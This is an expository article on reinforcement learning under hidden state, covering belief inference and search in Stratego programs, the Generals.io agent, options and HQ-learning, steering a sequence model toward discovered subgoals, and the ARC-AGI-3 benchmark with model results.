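$$b(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x)$$

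This is Bayes' rule again, but here the opponent chooses both $p$ and $\pi$ and can change them. In the tiger problem, the sounds were 85% reliable whatever the agent did.

Suppose an unknown piece approaches a player's Marshal, and before this move it was equally likely to be the Spy or a Scout, a weak piece that poses no threat. If the opponent would approach only with the Spy, the piece is certainly the Spy. If the opponent would always approach with the Spy and would bluff with a Scout half the time, the probability of a Spy is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If the opponent would always approach with either piece, the probability is still 50%. What the player should infer from the move therefore depends on the strategy they assume the opponent is using.

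The bluff also works best when it is rare, because "the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", as one researcher says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). Good players therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In games like Stratego, this usually involves choosing some moves at random with the right probabilities.

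If the opponent's strategy were fixed, Stratego would be an ordinary POMDP, and a player's belief about the hidden pieces would be a state in Hutter's sense. But while both sides are still learning, the correct belief for a given history changes with their strategies, so a program can't find the right states first and then learn to act in them.

### Self-play with a brake

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, starts by playing randomly and learns from games against itself. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. A move network gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Both networks learn from the result of each game.

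Simple self-play can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock too often learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again, without settling on the equilibrium of one third each. Ataraxos slows this down with two penalties. Leaving out some technical details, each update of the move network looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

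The advantage $A$ is how much better a move turned out than the network predicted, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The first penalty pulls the policy towards $\rho$, which picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The second keeps the policy close to the one that played the latest games.

The main idea is to reduce the pull and the size of the updates together. Sokota and colleagues' formulas lower $\alpha$ from 0.05 to about 0.002 over some 42,000 rounds of training. The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, stays constant for about 2,300 rounds and then falls to a twentieth of its initial value. Large updates are safe early on because the pull is strong. The pull has to weaken later because it would otherwise keep the policy too random, and smaller updates then prevent the cycles from returning. When Sokota and colleagues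 weakened the pull too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

### Guessing the pieces one at a time

After this training, Sokota and colleagues trained a third network, the belief network, on games that the finished program played against itself. The simulator has the true identity of every piece, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The network sees what one player could see and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces in order across the board, taking its earlier guesses into account:

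$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,h)$$

The order matters because the pieces are not independent. There is only one Marshal, so if the network guesses that the first piece is the Marshal, none of the others can be. The network generates arrangements one by one instead of listing them all, and likely ones come up more often.

Ataraxos draws new guesses before every move, instead of carrying old ones forward as a particle filter does. It also avoids the problem of turning a pile of particles into an input for the policy, because it plays each sampled board forward instead. Before each move it does the following:

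1. It samples about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that makes 50 arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. It tries every legal move on every sampled board and continues each game for another 39 moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value $\hat q$ for each legal move, on a scale from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
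4. It updates the policy for this one position and draws its move from the result.

The last step uses the same penalties as training, and has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{search}} \;\propto\; \left[e^{\hat q}\,\rho^{\alpha}\,\pi^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002,\quad \beta = 0.02$$

Suppose the move network gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20%, $\rho$ is the same for both, and the search values the second move 0.05 higher. Although that difference is only 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, the formula raises the second move's probability from 20% to 73%.

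In the simulated games, each side acts only on what it could see. A simpler search would solve each sampled board as if all the pieces were face up. This assumes that the player will soon know which board is real, an error called strategy fusion. The search would therefore assign no value to a move that only reveals information, and in the tiger problem it would never choose to listen.

The simulated opponent always plays like Ataraxos, and the belief network's predictions are based on the same assumption. The beliefs, moves and values are therefore consistent with each other, but they describe a human opponent only to the extent that the human plays like Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training to make it less dependent on familiar positions.

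### Fifteen wins against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program's strategy would not change, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, reports that the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

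Training cost less than $8,000. The setup and move networks took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors. The belief network, which estimates the hidden pieces, took four days on four of them, so it used one eighth of the total processor time. During the match, the search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one processor.

Sokota and colleagues used the same methods for three other games. Barrage is a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. In Hanabi, the players work as a team and see everyone's cards except their own. *Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In each game, they tested the program with and without search:

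| Game and measure | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage against Niemeijer, 50 games each | 26 wins, 21 losses, 3 draws | 31 wins, 14 losses, 5 draws |
| Hanabi with two players, perfect games | 70% | 78% |
| Hanabi with five players, perfect games | 27% | 58% |
| *Dou dizhu*, average score against PerfectDou, the previous best program | 0.152 | 0.199 |

The trained policy was already strong in these games. In Barrage it also beat two other top-ranked players without search. The improvement against Niemeijer is too small to be certain after 50 games in each series, although he had studied the program's setups by the second. Search helped most in five-player Hanabi, where the share of perfect games rose steadily as more players used it.

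### DeepNash, with no belief network

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash. The program plays directly from a trained policy, without search, apart from a few fixed rules that filter out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. Perolat and colleagues state that they build no explicit model of the probabilities of the opponent's pieces. However, the program's input does include the last 40 moves and the types that each piece can still be, given what has happened so far.

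DeepNash also adjusts rewards during training to keep its policy from cycling. It loses reward when it chooses a move more often than a reference policy would, and gains reward when its opponent does so. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and training continues. In a small coin-matching game, Perolat and colleagues started with a reference that chose heads 99.9% of the time. The policy settled at 89.6% heads in the first round, and repeated rounds provably approach a Nash equilibrium.

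The resulting policy behaves as if it takes hidden information into account. In one game, DeepNash had lost two strong pieces but rated its chance of winning at about 70%. Most of its pieces had not moved, while it had seen several of its opponent's strongest ones. In another game, it chased a strong piece with a Scout, as if the Scout were its Marshal. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. These examples suggest that the network internally estimates what the hidden pieces are, though Perolat and colleagues didn't measure this.

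DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, a website for Stratego players, and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program, argue that most strong players had left the site by then and that the remaining opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs can't play each other.

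Ataraxos is clearly stronger than DeepNash, but its belief network may not be the reason, since its network design and training method also differ. Its training used about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost several hundred times less. The belief network can't explain these savings, because policy training finished before that network existed.

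### A hidden general in the fog

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players build up armies on a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, called the general. A player sees only their own cells, the cells next to them, and a scoreboard showing the enemy's total land and army. The player mainly doesn't know where the enemy's general is and where the enemy's armies are gathering.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without search or a belief network. It learned by PPO from wins and losses alone. After seven days of training on four processors, it led the public rankings for ten weeks in a row. It beat the two strongest human players 189-67 and 32-18.

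As with DeepNash, people decided in advance what the Generals.io agent should remember. Its input includes the cells it has explored, the positions of any bases it has seen, the size and age of the last enemy army seen in each cell, and the scoreboard totals from the last 512 turns. Straka (2026) explains in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that the developers chose this over a learned memory partly to keep training fast. He expects that a learned memory or an explicit belief model would make the agent stronger, but has not tested either.

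Straka and colleagues did find something like a belief inside the network. The network divides the board into 64 patches, and its 56 attention heads weigh information from different patches. They compared the patch that one head weighted most with the true position of the enemy's general:

| Stage of the game | Correct patch | Correct or neighbouring patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
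| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the general | 94% | 99% |

Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. Nobody trained this head to find the general, so the agent apparently learned to estimate its position because doing so helped it win. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent uses this head to choose its moves. To test that, Straka and colleagues would have to change the head's output and check whether the agent plays differently.

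The agent won 13-0 against Human.exe, a program with hand-written rules that explicitly tracks hidden armies and infers the general's position. Human.exe is weaker for many other reasons, so this isn't a clean test of explicit belief tracking, but it shows that an explicit belief doesn't make up for the lack of a good policy.

Exploration also remained a problem because an untrained agent on a full-sized board almost never captures the enemy's general, so it receives almost no useful reward. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance in stages.

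### How much did the belief network add?

Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) calls the belief network Ataraxos's key advantage. Sokota and colleagues tested this by measuring the program's Elo rating, a score of playing strength, with different kinds of search:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091-2100 |
| Search with the belief network, 200 simulated games of 10 moves | 2169 | 2153-2186 |
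| Search with the belief network, 1,000 simulated games of 40 moves | 2218 | 2177-2266 |
| The same search with beliefs for a random opponent | 2148 | 2108-2188 |
| The same search with the belief network but no penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 | 1701-1761 |

The version that beat Niemeijer, in the third row, rates 123 points above the program without search, which by the Elo formula means scoring about 67% against it. Search with beliefs for a random opponent adds 53 of these points, and the belief network adds the other 70. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

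These 70 points measure only what the program gains by learning how its opponent tends to arrange and move the pieces. Beliefs for a random opponent still contain everything that follows from the rules, such as that a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb and that there is never a second Marshal. Sokota and colleagues also didn't readjust the search after replacing the beliefs, so a version tuned for the simpler beliefs might have lost fewer points.

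The last row of the table shows that the update rule can matter far more than the beliefs. Without the penalty, if $\rho$ gives both moves equal weight, a move that looks 0.02 better becomes about 22,000 times as probable. The program then plays much worse than it does without search, even though its belief network is unchanged. According to Sokota and colleagues, this search exploits quirks of the program's own move network that other opponents don't share.

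Even the version without search receives, for every square, the probability of each type of hidden piece under random play. Hundreds of other inputs record, for example, which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others. Hutter said designers usually do this kind of work by hand. The move network can also learn to combine these clues into better estimates. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with random ones during training, the program improved much less. They attribute this partly to the move network learning bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces.

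Self-play teaches the network both to estimate the hidden pieces and to act, so one can't attribute the Elo of 2095 to stable training and the rest to estimation. Researchers could separate the two better by measuring how much information the move network's activity contains about the hidden pieces, as Lambrechts and colleagues did with mazes.

The training experiments also don't show how well the program would have learned without the pull towards random play. Sokota and colleagues found that performance depended on gradually reducing both this pull and the learning rate, and on training only with the moves that had the largest advantages, positive or negative. But their tests changed how the pull weakened over time and did not remove it. The Generals.io agent trained stably without an explicit penalty for moving away from the previous policy, though PPO limits the size of each update in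 another way. Straka and colleagues also tried three schedules for its learning rate and randomness, and all three worked about equally well.

This kind of training may not need specialised methods. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a test of the long-held assumption that game-theoretic algorithms would clearly beat general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Straka reports no such advantage across more than 7,000 training runs. This supports part of the claim that ordinary methods suffice once the states are known. In Stratego, though, the designers had the complete list of states from the start, and most of the computation still went into learning a policy.

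## Tasks made of subgoals: hidden goals found inside a sequence model

A Stratego player infers what a piece is from how it moves, and an observer can infer a person's goal in much the same way. Someone crossing a kitchen may be heading for the kettle or the fridge, and their first few steps may fit both. The goal is a hidden state to the observer and usually stays the same for many steps. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds behaviour out of sequences of steps that share a goal, so an agent can choose between "go to the kettle" and "go to the fridge" instead of choosing every movement separately.

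### Actions that last many steps

The standard definition of an abstract action comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call it an option. It has three parts:

- a start condition $I$, the set of states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy $\pi(s,a)$, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running
- a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$

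An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door, have the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and end once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose among single actions and longer options in the same way.

Q-learning needs only a small change. If the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ and it ends $k$ steps later in $s'$, the update is

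$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\bigr]$$

where $r$ is now the discounted reward from all $k$ steps. Ordinary Q-learning passes information about a reward back by one step per update. With options that last ten steps each, three updates can carry it back 30 steps.

The running option also serves as memory. As Sutton and colleagues point out, an agent may pass through the same state while picking up an object and while putting it down, and the two options may require different actions there. The agent's next action then depends on what it decided earlier, even if each option's policy depends only on the current state. An agent doesn't need this memory to act well in an MDP, but in a POMDP the memory can make up for information missing from the current observation.

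Options alone don't remove perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) points out that the current observation usually isn't enough to choose an option in a POMDP, just as it isn't enough to choose a single action. The agent also needs some record of which options it has finished.

### HQ-learning: a team that takes turns

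*HQ-Learning* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1997) uses such a record as the agent's only memory. It splits a task with hidden state into a sequence of subtasks, each of which a memoryless policy can solve.

A small maze from cybertronai's *hq-learning-pomdp*, a reimplementation of the method, shows how this works. Its five corridors are joined at alternate ends, so the path zigzags from top to bottom. The agent sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. The middle of every corridor looks the same, but the agent has to walk east in the first, west in the second, east in the third, and so on. A memoryless policy that always walks east in the middle of a corridor gets through the first one and then keeps turning back in the second.

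HQ-learning uses a team of subagents that act in a fixed order. Each one has its own Q-table for choosing actions. All but the last also have an HQ-table, which scores every observation as a possible subgoal. The first subagent picks a subgoal and acts until the agent sees that observation, and then the second takes over. In the zigzag maze, the first subagent could walk east and hand over at the corner where the path turns down. The second could go down and then west until the next corner. With five subagents, the agent can work out which corridor it is in from which subagent is in charge.

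The HQ-tables learn much as a Q-table does. If subagent $i$ hands over at subgoal $\hat o$ after $\Delta t$ steps and has collected reward $R_i$, its score for that subgoal moves towards

$$R_i + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,\max_{o} \mathrm{HQ}_{i+1}(o)$$

so a subgoal scores well if the next subagent can do well from there.

*Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) treats such a team as a special case of a policy graph. Each node of the graph specifies an action, and the next observation determines which node comes next. A policy graph can store information for any length of time, but only a limited amount of it. In HQ-learning, control also never returns to an earlier subagent, so the zigzag maze takes five subagents, although two would be enough if they could alternate. The paper proves that even without this restriction, finding the best deterministic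 graph of a given size is NP-hard.

The main maze in the 1997 paper had 62 free cells, nine different observations and a shortest path of 28 steps, and solving it required at least three subagents. According to cybertronai, the paper reports that HQ-learning found the shortest path and memoryless Q-learning failed completely. The reimplementation did not reproduce this difference in its own maze, which has 29 cells and also a shortest path of 28 steps. By the end of training, both methods reached the goal every time but took about 123 steps on average, and both failed when exploration was switched off.

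The subagents had not learned to share the work. In cybertronai's reading of the update rules, a subagent that reaches the goal itself gets credit for the full reward, while one that hands over gets only a discounted estimate. The HQ-tables came to give higher values to subgoals that rarely triggered a handover, which leaves a single memoryless agent. Adding a penalty for every step did not solve the problem. The reimplementation was run only once, with a quarter of the original training trials, so it is weak evidence about the original result. But it shows that reward alone may not lead an agent to divide a task usefully.

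### Learning from agents with unknown goals

Another source of subgoals is the behaviour of agents that already have them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network at Google to predict what such agents would do next. The training data contained observations and actions, with no rewards and no information about the agents' goals. The network had to predict each action from everything before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. (It also learned to predict the next observation.)

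In both tasks, an agent has to visit coloured cells in a particular order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing before that.

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 7×7 cells, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4×4 cells, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| What the agent controls | One of four directions | The torque on eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot |
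| A subgoal | One of four fixed pairs of colours | One colour |
| Sequences in the training data | 3 subgoals | 3 subgoals |
| Sequence in the test | 6 subgoals | 4 subgoals |
| Longest episode | 100 steps | 500 steps |

The test sequences also contain only transitions between subgoals that are absent from training. Of the 12 possible transitions from one of the four subgoals to another, eight appear in the training sequences and the other four make up the test sequences. An agent that has learned only which subgoal usually comes next will therefore go wrong at the first transition.

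Predicting single actions can teach a network about goals because the goal affects what an agent does next. Suppose a red cell lies three cells up and three to the right, while a blue cell lies straight up. An agent heading for blue always moves up. One heading for red moves up or right with equal probability. If both goals are equally likely at first, one step up raises the probability of blue to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. The best prediction is then that the agent will move up again with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it moves right instead, the goal must be red. To predict well, the network needs something equivalent to a belief about the current goal:

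$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_g b(g)\,\pi_g(a \mid o)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the probability of subgoal $g$ given the history $h$, and $\pi_g$ is the way an agent with that subgoal behaves.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this belief with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the subgoal from the network's activations. In the grid world, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Guessing among the four subgoals would give about 25%. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because just after an agent changes its subgoal, its movements may not yet show where it is going. The probability that the probes assigned to the correct subgoal also rose as the agent moved towards it, as expected of a belief. Comparing the probes' predictions with the exact belief, as Lambrechts and colleagues did for mazes, would show how much of the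 error was avoidable.

### Steering the network

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In Generals.io, an attention head located the enemy's general, but it was unclear whether the network used that information. Kobayashi and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the activations and watching what the agent did.

At each step, the network's layers pass along a vector of 256 numbers called the residual stream. If $e_t$ is this vector at a chosen layer, the steering equation is

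$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t\,e_t$$

where $U_t$, the controller, is a matrix that mixes the numbers in $e_t$ and adds the result back. The rest of the network then computes an action as usual. The same controller can stay on for many steps. The activations change as the agent moves, so the agent can turn around a wall and still head for the same colour.

In the first test, the researchers used the true subgoal labels to train one controller for each subgoal, without changing the network. They then switched on the controllers in the order the new task required. The agent had a high success rate on the longer sequences. The network had therefore learned reusable routines for reaching each subgoal, and a linear change was enough to select one.

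Steering worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still decode the subgoal from later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn the subgoal into individual movements. If so, a change near the output would come too late to influence most of that computation.

### Learning what to do and when to switch

The next step was to find the controllers without labels. For this, the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, and kept the first one frozen, meaning that its weights no longer changed. The metacontroller works on recorded episodes:

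1. It reads the activations from the whole episode, including the part that comes later.
2. At each step, it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to use.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into a controller $U_t$.
5. The frozen network, with this controller applied, predicts the agent's next action.

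The switching equation is

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

If $\beta_t$ is 0, the agent keeps the previous code and continues with its routine, and if $\beta_t$ is 1, the new proposal replaces that code. ELMUR updates its memory slots with the same formula, so the current routine here is the content of a memory.

During training, the metacontroller can use future steps as well as past ones, because an agent's first steps often don't reveal its goal. The switch uses only past steps because it must later work as a stopping rule, when there is no recording of the future.

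Training rewards the metacontroller for accurate predictions and penalises it for every proposal whose distribution differs from standard random noise. Proposals that the switch doesn't use can remain pure noise and incur no penalty. The metacontroller can therefore predict a long walk to a blue cell with the least penalty by proposing one informative code at the start and keeping it until the ant arrives.

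After training, the switch stayed near 0 for most of an episode and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent changed its subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division into subgoals "essentially perfect". They did not tell the metacontroller how many subgoals there were or how long each lasted, and the training objective did not penalise frequent switching directly.

Freezing the network was essential. When both networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning, and kept the same code for the rest of the episode. The predictions could still be good, because a network that is still training can learn to produce a whole sequence from a single code. But such a code can't be used to build a new sequence out of familiar parts.

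The metacontroller discovers states by adjusting one set of weights, whereas Hutter's program would search through explicit maps, listing possible sets of subgoals and comparing their scores. The frozen network already contains a belief that can spread over several subgoals at once.

### Reinforcement learning over the learned controls

Even when it starts from a trained network, an agent that samples one action at a time completes the test sequence only about once in a million attempts. The learning algorithm, a variant of GRPO (a method often used to train language models), compares each episode's reward with the average of its batch. If every episode in a batch fails, all the differences are zero and the policy doesn't change. With 1,000 episodes per batch, this would happen in about 999 of every 1,000 batches.

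Kobayashi and colleagues therefore let reinforcement learning choose codes instead of movements, which they call internal RL:

1. A new policy reads the frozen network's activations and picks a code $z$.
2. The decoder turns the code into a controller, and the frozen network moves the agent under its influence.
3. The same code stays active until the switch passes a threshold.
4. The policy then picks another code.
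5. When the episode ends, the final reward updates only this policy.

In terms of options, each code selects a policy, the learned switch provides the stopping rule, and a new option can start whenever the previous one stops. The new policy is recurrent, so it can remember what the agent has already done. It needs this memory because the observations show where the coloured cells are but not which ones the agent has visited. The agent's progress through the sequence is therefore a second hidden state.

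If an agent in the grid world picked among the four subgoals at random and always reached the one it picked, it would get six in the right order about once in 4,096 attempts. That is about 250 times more often than once in a million, and about one in five batches of 1,000 episodes would contain a success.

Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks. None of the alternatives learned them within a million episodes:

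| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single actions | Almost no successes to learn from |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Many early successes, but no lasting improvement |
| Internal RL after training both networks together | Success rate stayed near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method that finds subgoals in unlabelled demonstrations | Success rate stayed near zero |

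The second row best shows what remains hard once an agent has the right hidden variables. This version also learned codes from the demonstrations and used them on the frozen network. It started with a high success rate compared with the other alternatives, so exploration was not its main problem. But in the grid world it had to make up to 100 choices per episode instead of about six, and a single reward at the end gave little indication of which ones had mattered.

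Kobayashi and colleagues support this explanation with a calculation for an episode with only one subgoal. The noise in each update grows with the number of steps when reinforcement learning adjusts the policy through every action, but not when it treats the code as the action. Persistent routines therefore help with credit assignment as well as exploration.

The baselines leave out an intermediate case, in which every code lasts for a fixed number of steps. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026), for example, uses macro-actions made of a fixed number of ordinary actions. A fixed length would also reduce the number of choices, so testing it here would show how much of the benefit comes from stopping at the right moment.

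The successful and failed methods in the first row used the same kind of learning algorithm. This fits the view that ordinary methods suffice once an agent has the right representation. But the representation here included a set of skills, and the ant wouldn't have learned how to walk to a blue cell just from a label saying that the current subgoal was blue.

### What the training data supplied

The researchers warn that the large advantage of internal RL "must still be taken with care" because the ant and the grid world are small tasks that they designed around subgoals. The training data also contained every subgoal that the test required, so the agent had to discover a new order for them but never had to invent a new routine.

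The demonstrations came from experts that could already solve the individual parts of the task. In the grid world, a program computed the shortest paths for the expert agents. The expert ant learned by reinforcement learning, but it received the correct direction for each cell and an extra reward for moving that way. The main experiment therefore does not show how an agent would get useful demonstrations for a task that nobody can yet do.

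The first network learned about subgoals even when the experts sometimes acted at random, but the metacontroller got worse at separating the subgoals as the demonstrations got noisier. The researchers therefore trained it on nearly optimal behaviour. Recordings of people would contain hesitations, mistakes and changes of mind, which a switch might have trouble distinguishing from new subgoals.

The process also depended partly on reward. The strength of the penalty on the codes affects whether the metacontroller finds the right subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues chose the value that gave the best reinforcement learning results on the test task. They tuned the alternatives the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone with a new task might have to repeat the whole procedure for several values.

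A more direct test of the codes gave modest results. The researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a certain colour, then switched them on in the middle of other episodes with different layouts. This raised the ant's chance of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, they used a code to send the ant from one colour to another that never followed it in the training data, and success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes carry over to new situations, but not reliably. They came from random sampling, so reinforcement learning may well find better ones.

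The comparison also gave ordinary reinforcement learning the hardest version of the task, because the agent trained only on the full sequence. A curriculum might have helped. Straka and colleagues began Generals.io with the two generals close together, and training here could similarly reward sequences of two subgoals first and then longer ones. Someone would have to know which shorter tasks are useful, but this would show whether single-action learning fails in general or only when it starts with no successes.

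*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained models to simplify expressions by applying rewriting rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning first made the models better at applying single rules. They then discovered valid shortcuts that combined several rules, and reused them. After training, the models solved new problems that they had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained the same way to simplify logic circuits, also learned shortcuts that worked on problems with different variables.

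So a model can learn reusable routines without a metacontroller. But pretraining first had to organise the single rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress. The useful routines in the ant experiments also came from pretraining. The two studies had different tasks and initial success rates, so they don't show which approach is better.

### Subgoals also help when nothing is hidden

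The rewriting task was fully observable, so one could object that subgoals are not a hidden-state problem. Abstract actions can speed up learning even when the agent sees everything it needs.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent always knew its exact position. Each movement went in the intended direction two thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. In each room, the agent also had two ready-made options, one for each hallway, that took it there and stopped.

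With the goal in a hallway, a planner using these options found the best policy for the entire grid after two rounds of dynamic programming. With single steps, two rounds found it only for the cells near the goal. The options also helped Q-learning reach the goal much faster, even in the first episode, before the agent had learned anything about the goal's location. This is because an agent covers more ground by wandering randomly between hallways than between cells.

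Dayan and Hinton found a similar benefit with a hierarchy of managers in a simple maze. High-level managers learned to set tasks for lower-level ones, which learned to carry them out. The system explored more efficiently than standard Q-learning.

The wrong options can make things worse, though. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that could use only the hallway options did worse in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance on its way to a hallway. Letting it also take single steps solved this. Sutton and colleagues also cite work in which extra options slowed down planning.

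Hidden state can also occur without useful subgoals. In the tiger problem, the agent needs to count sounds, and a library of routines would add little. The noisy combination lock has a different random solution at every step, so it has no routine to reuse. HQ-learning's mazes involve both hidden state and useful subgoals, because the agent needs to know which stretch of the maze it is in before it can choose the right direction.

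The coloured-cell tasks contain both problems too, but exploration probably accounts for more of the difficulty. If the ant could see which colours it had already visited, it would no longer need to remember its progress. But it still wouldn't know which colour came next, and the network would still tend to follow the colour orders from its training data. Running the experiment with this information added would show how much of internal RL's advantage is due to hidden state.

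## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small turn-based video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn something new. Players get no instructions and only one attempt at each game. They also have no examples to copy, unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' ant, which learned from experts that could already reach every coloured cell.

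In the games that *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours at each turn. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts. A language model gets the grid as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and should win.

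The player can see every cell, but it doesn't know which cells form an object, what each key does or what ends a level. Some games also have internal variables that the grid doesn't show. The task is mainly state discovery because the player has to find the few features of the 4,096 cells that matter. It also has to learn the rules and guess the goal, and its only reward is reaching the next level.

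Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that a random player sometimes wins, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers rejected games in which a random player could beat any later level within a million steps. They also avoided text, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals.

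### Counting actions

The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. These tests also supply the standard for scoring. If a typical successful person needed $h$ actions for a level on a first attempt and the AI agent needed $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or 32%.

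Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason or run programs for hours between moves without lowering its score, so it benefits from testing ideas internally before trying them in the game.

### From under 1% to 100%

The winning program in a 2025 preview contest used reinforcement learning to train a network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying many actions until some combination worked. When the full benchmark launched in March 2026, none of the four leading language models that the Foundation listed scored above 0.5%.

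ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games, along with the models' descriptions of their reasoning. The models noticed a lot about how the games worked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth it had seen another key pour paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container and then pour. In another game, it beat the first level while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. It kept acting on that belief in the second level, where doing so no longer worked, and never recovered.

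Opus committed to one idea too early, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but kept switching between them without choosing one. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra in two setups that differ in what the model can carry from one turn to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer results that the Foundation released on December 4. The table combines these results with earlier scores and the best scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. All the scores are for the semi-private set of 55 games, which the Foundation doesn't publish.

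| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
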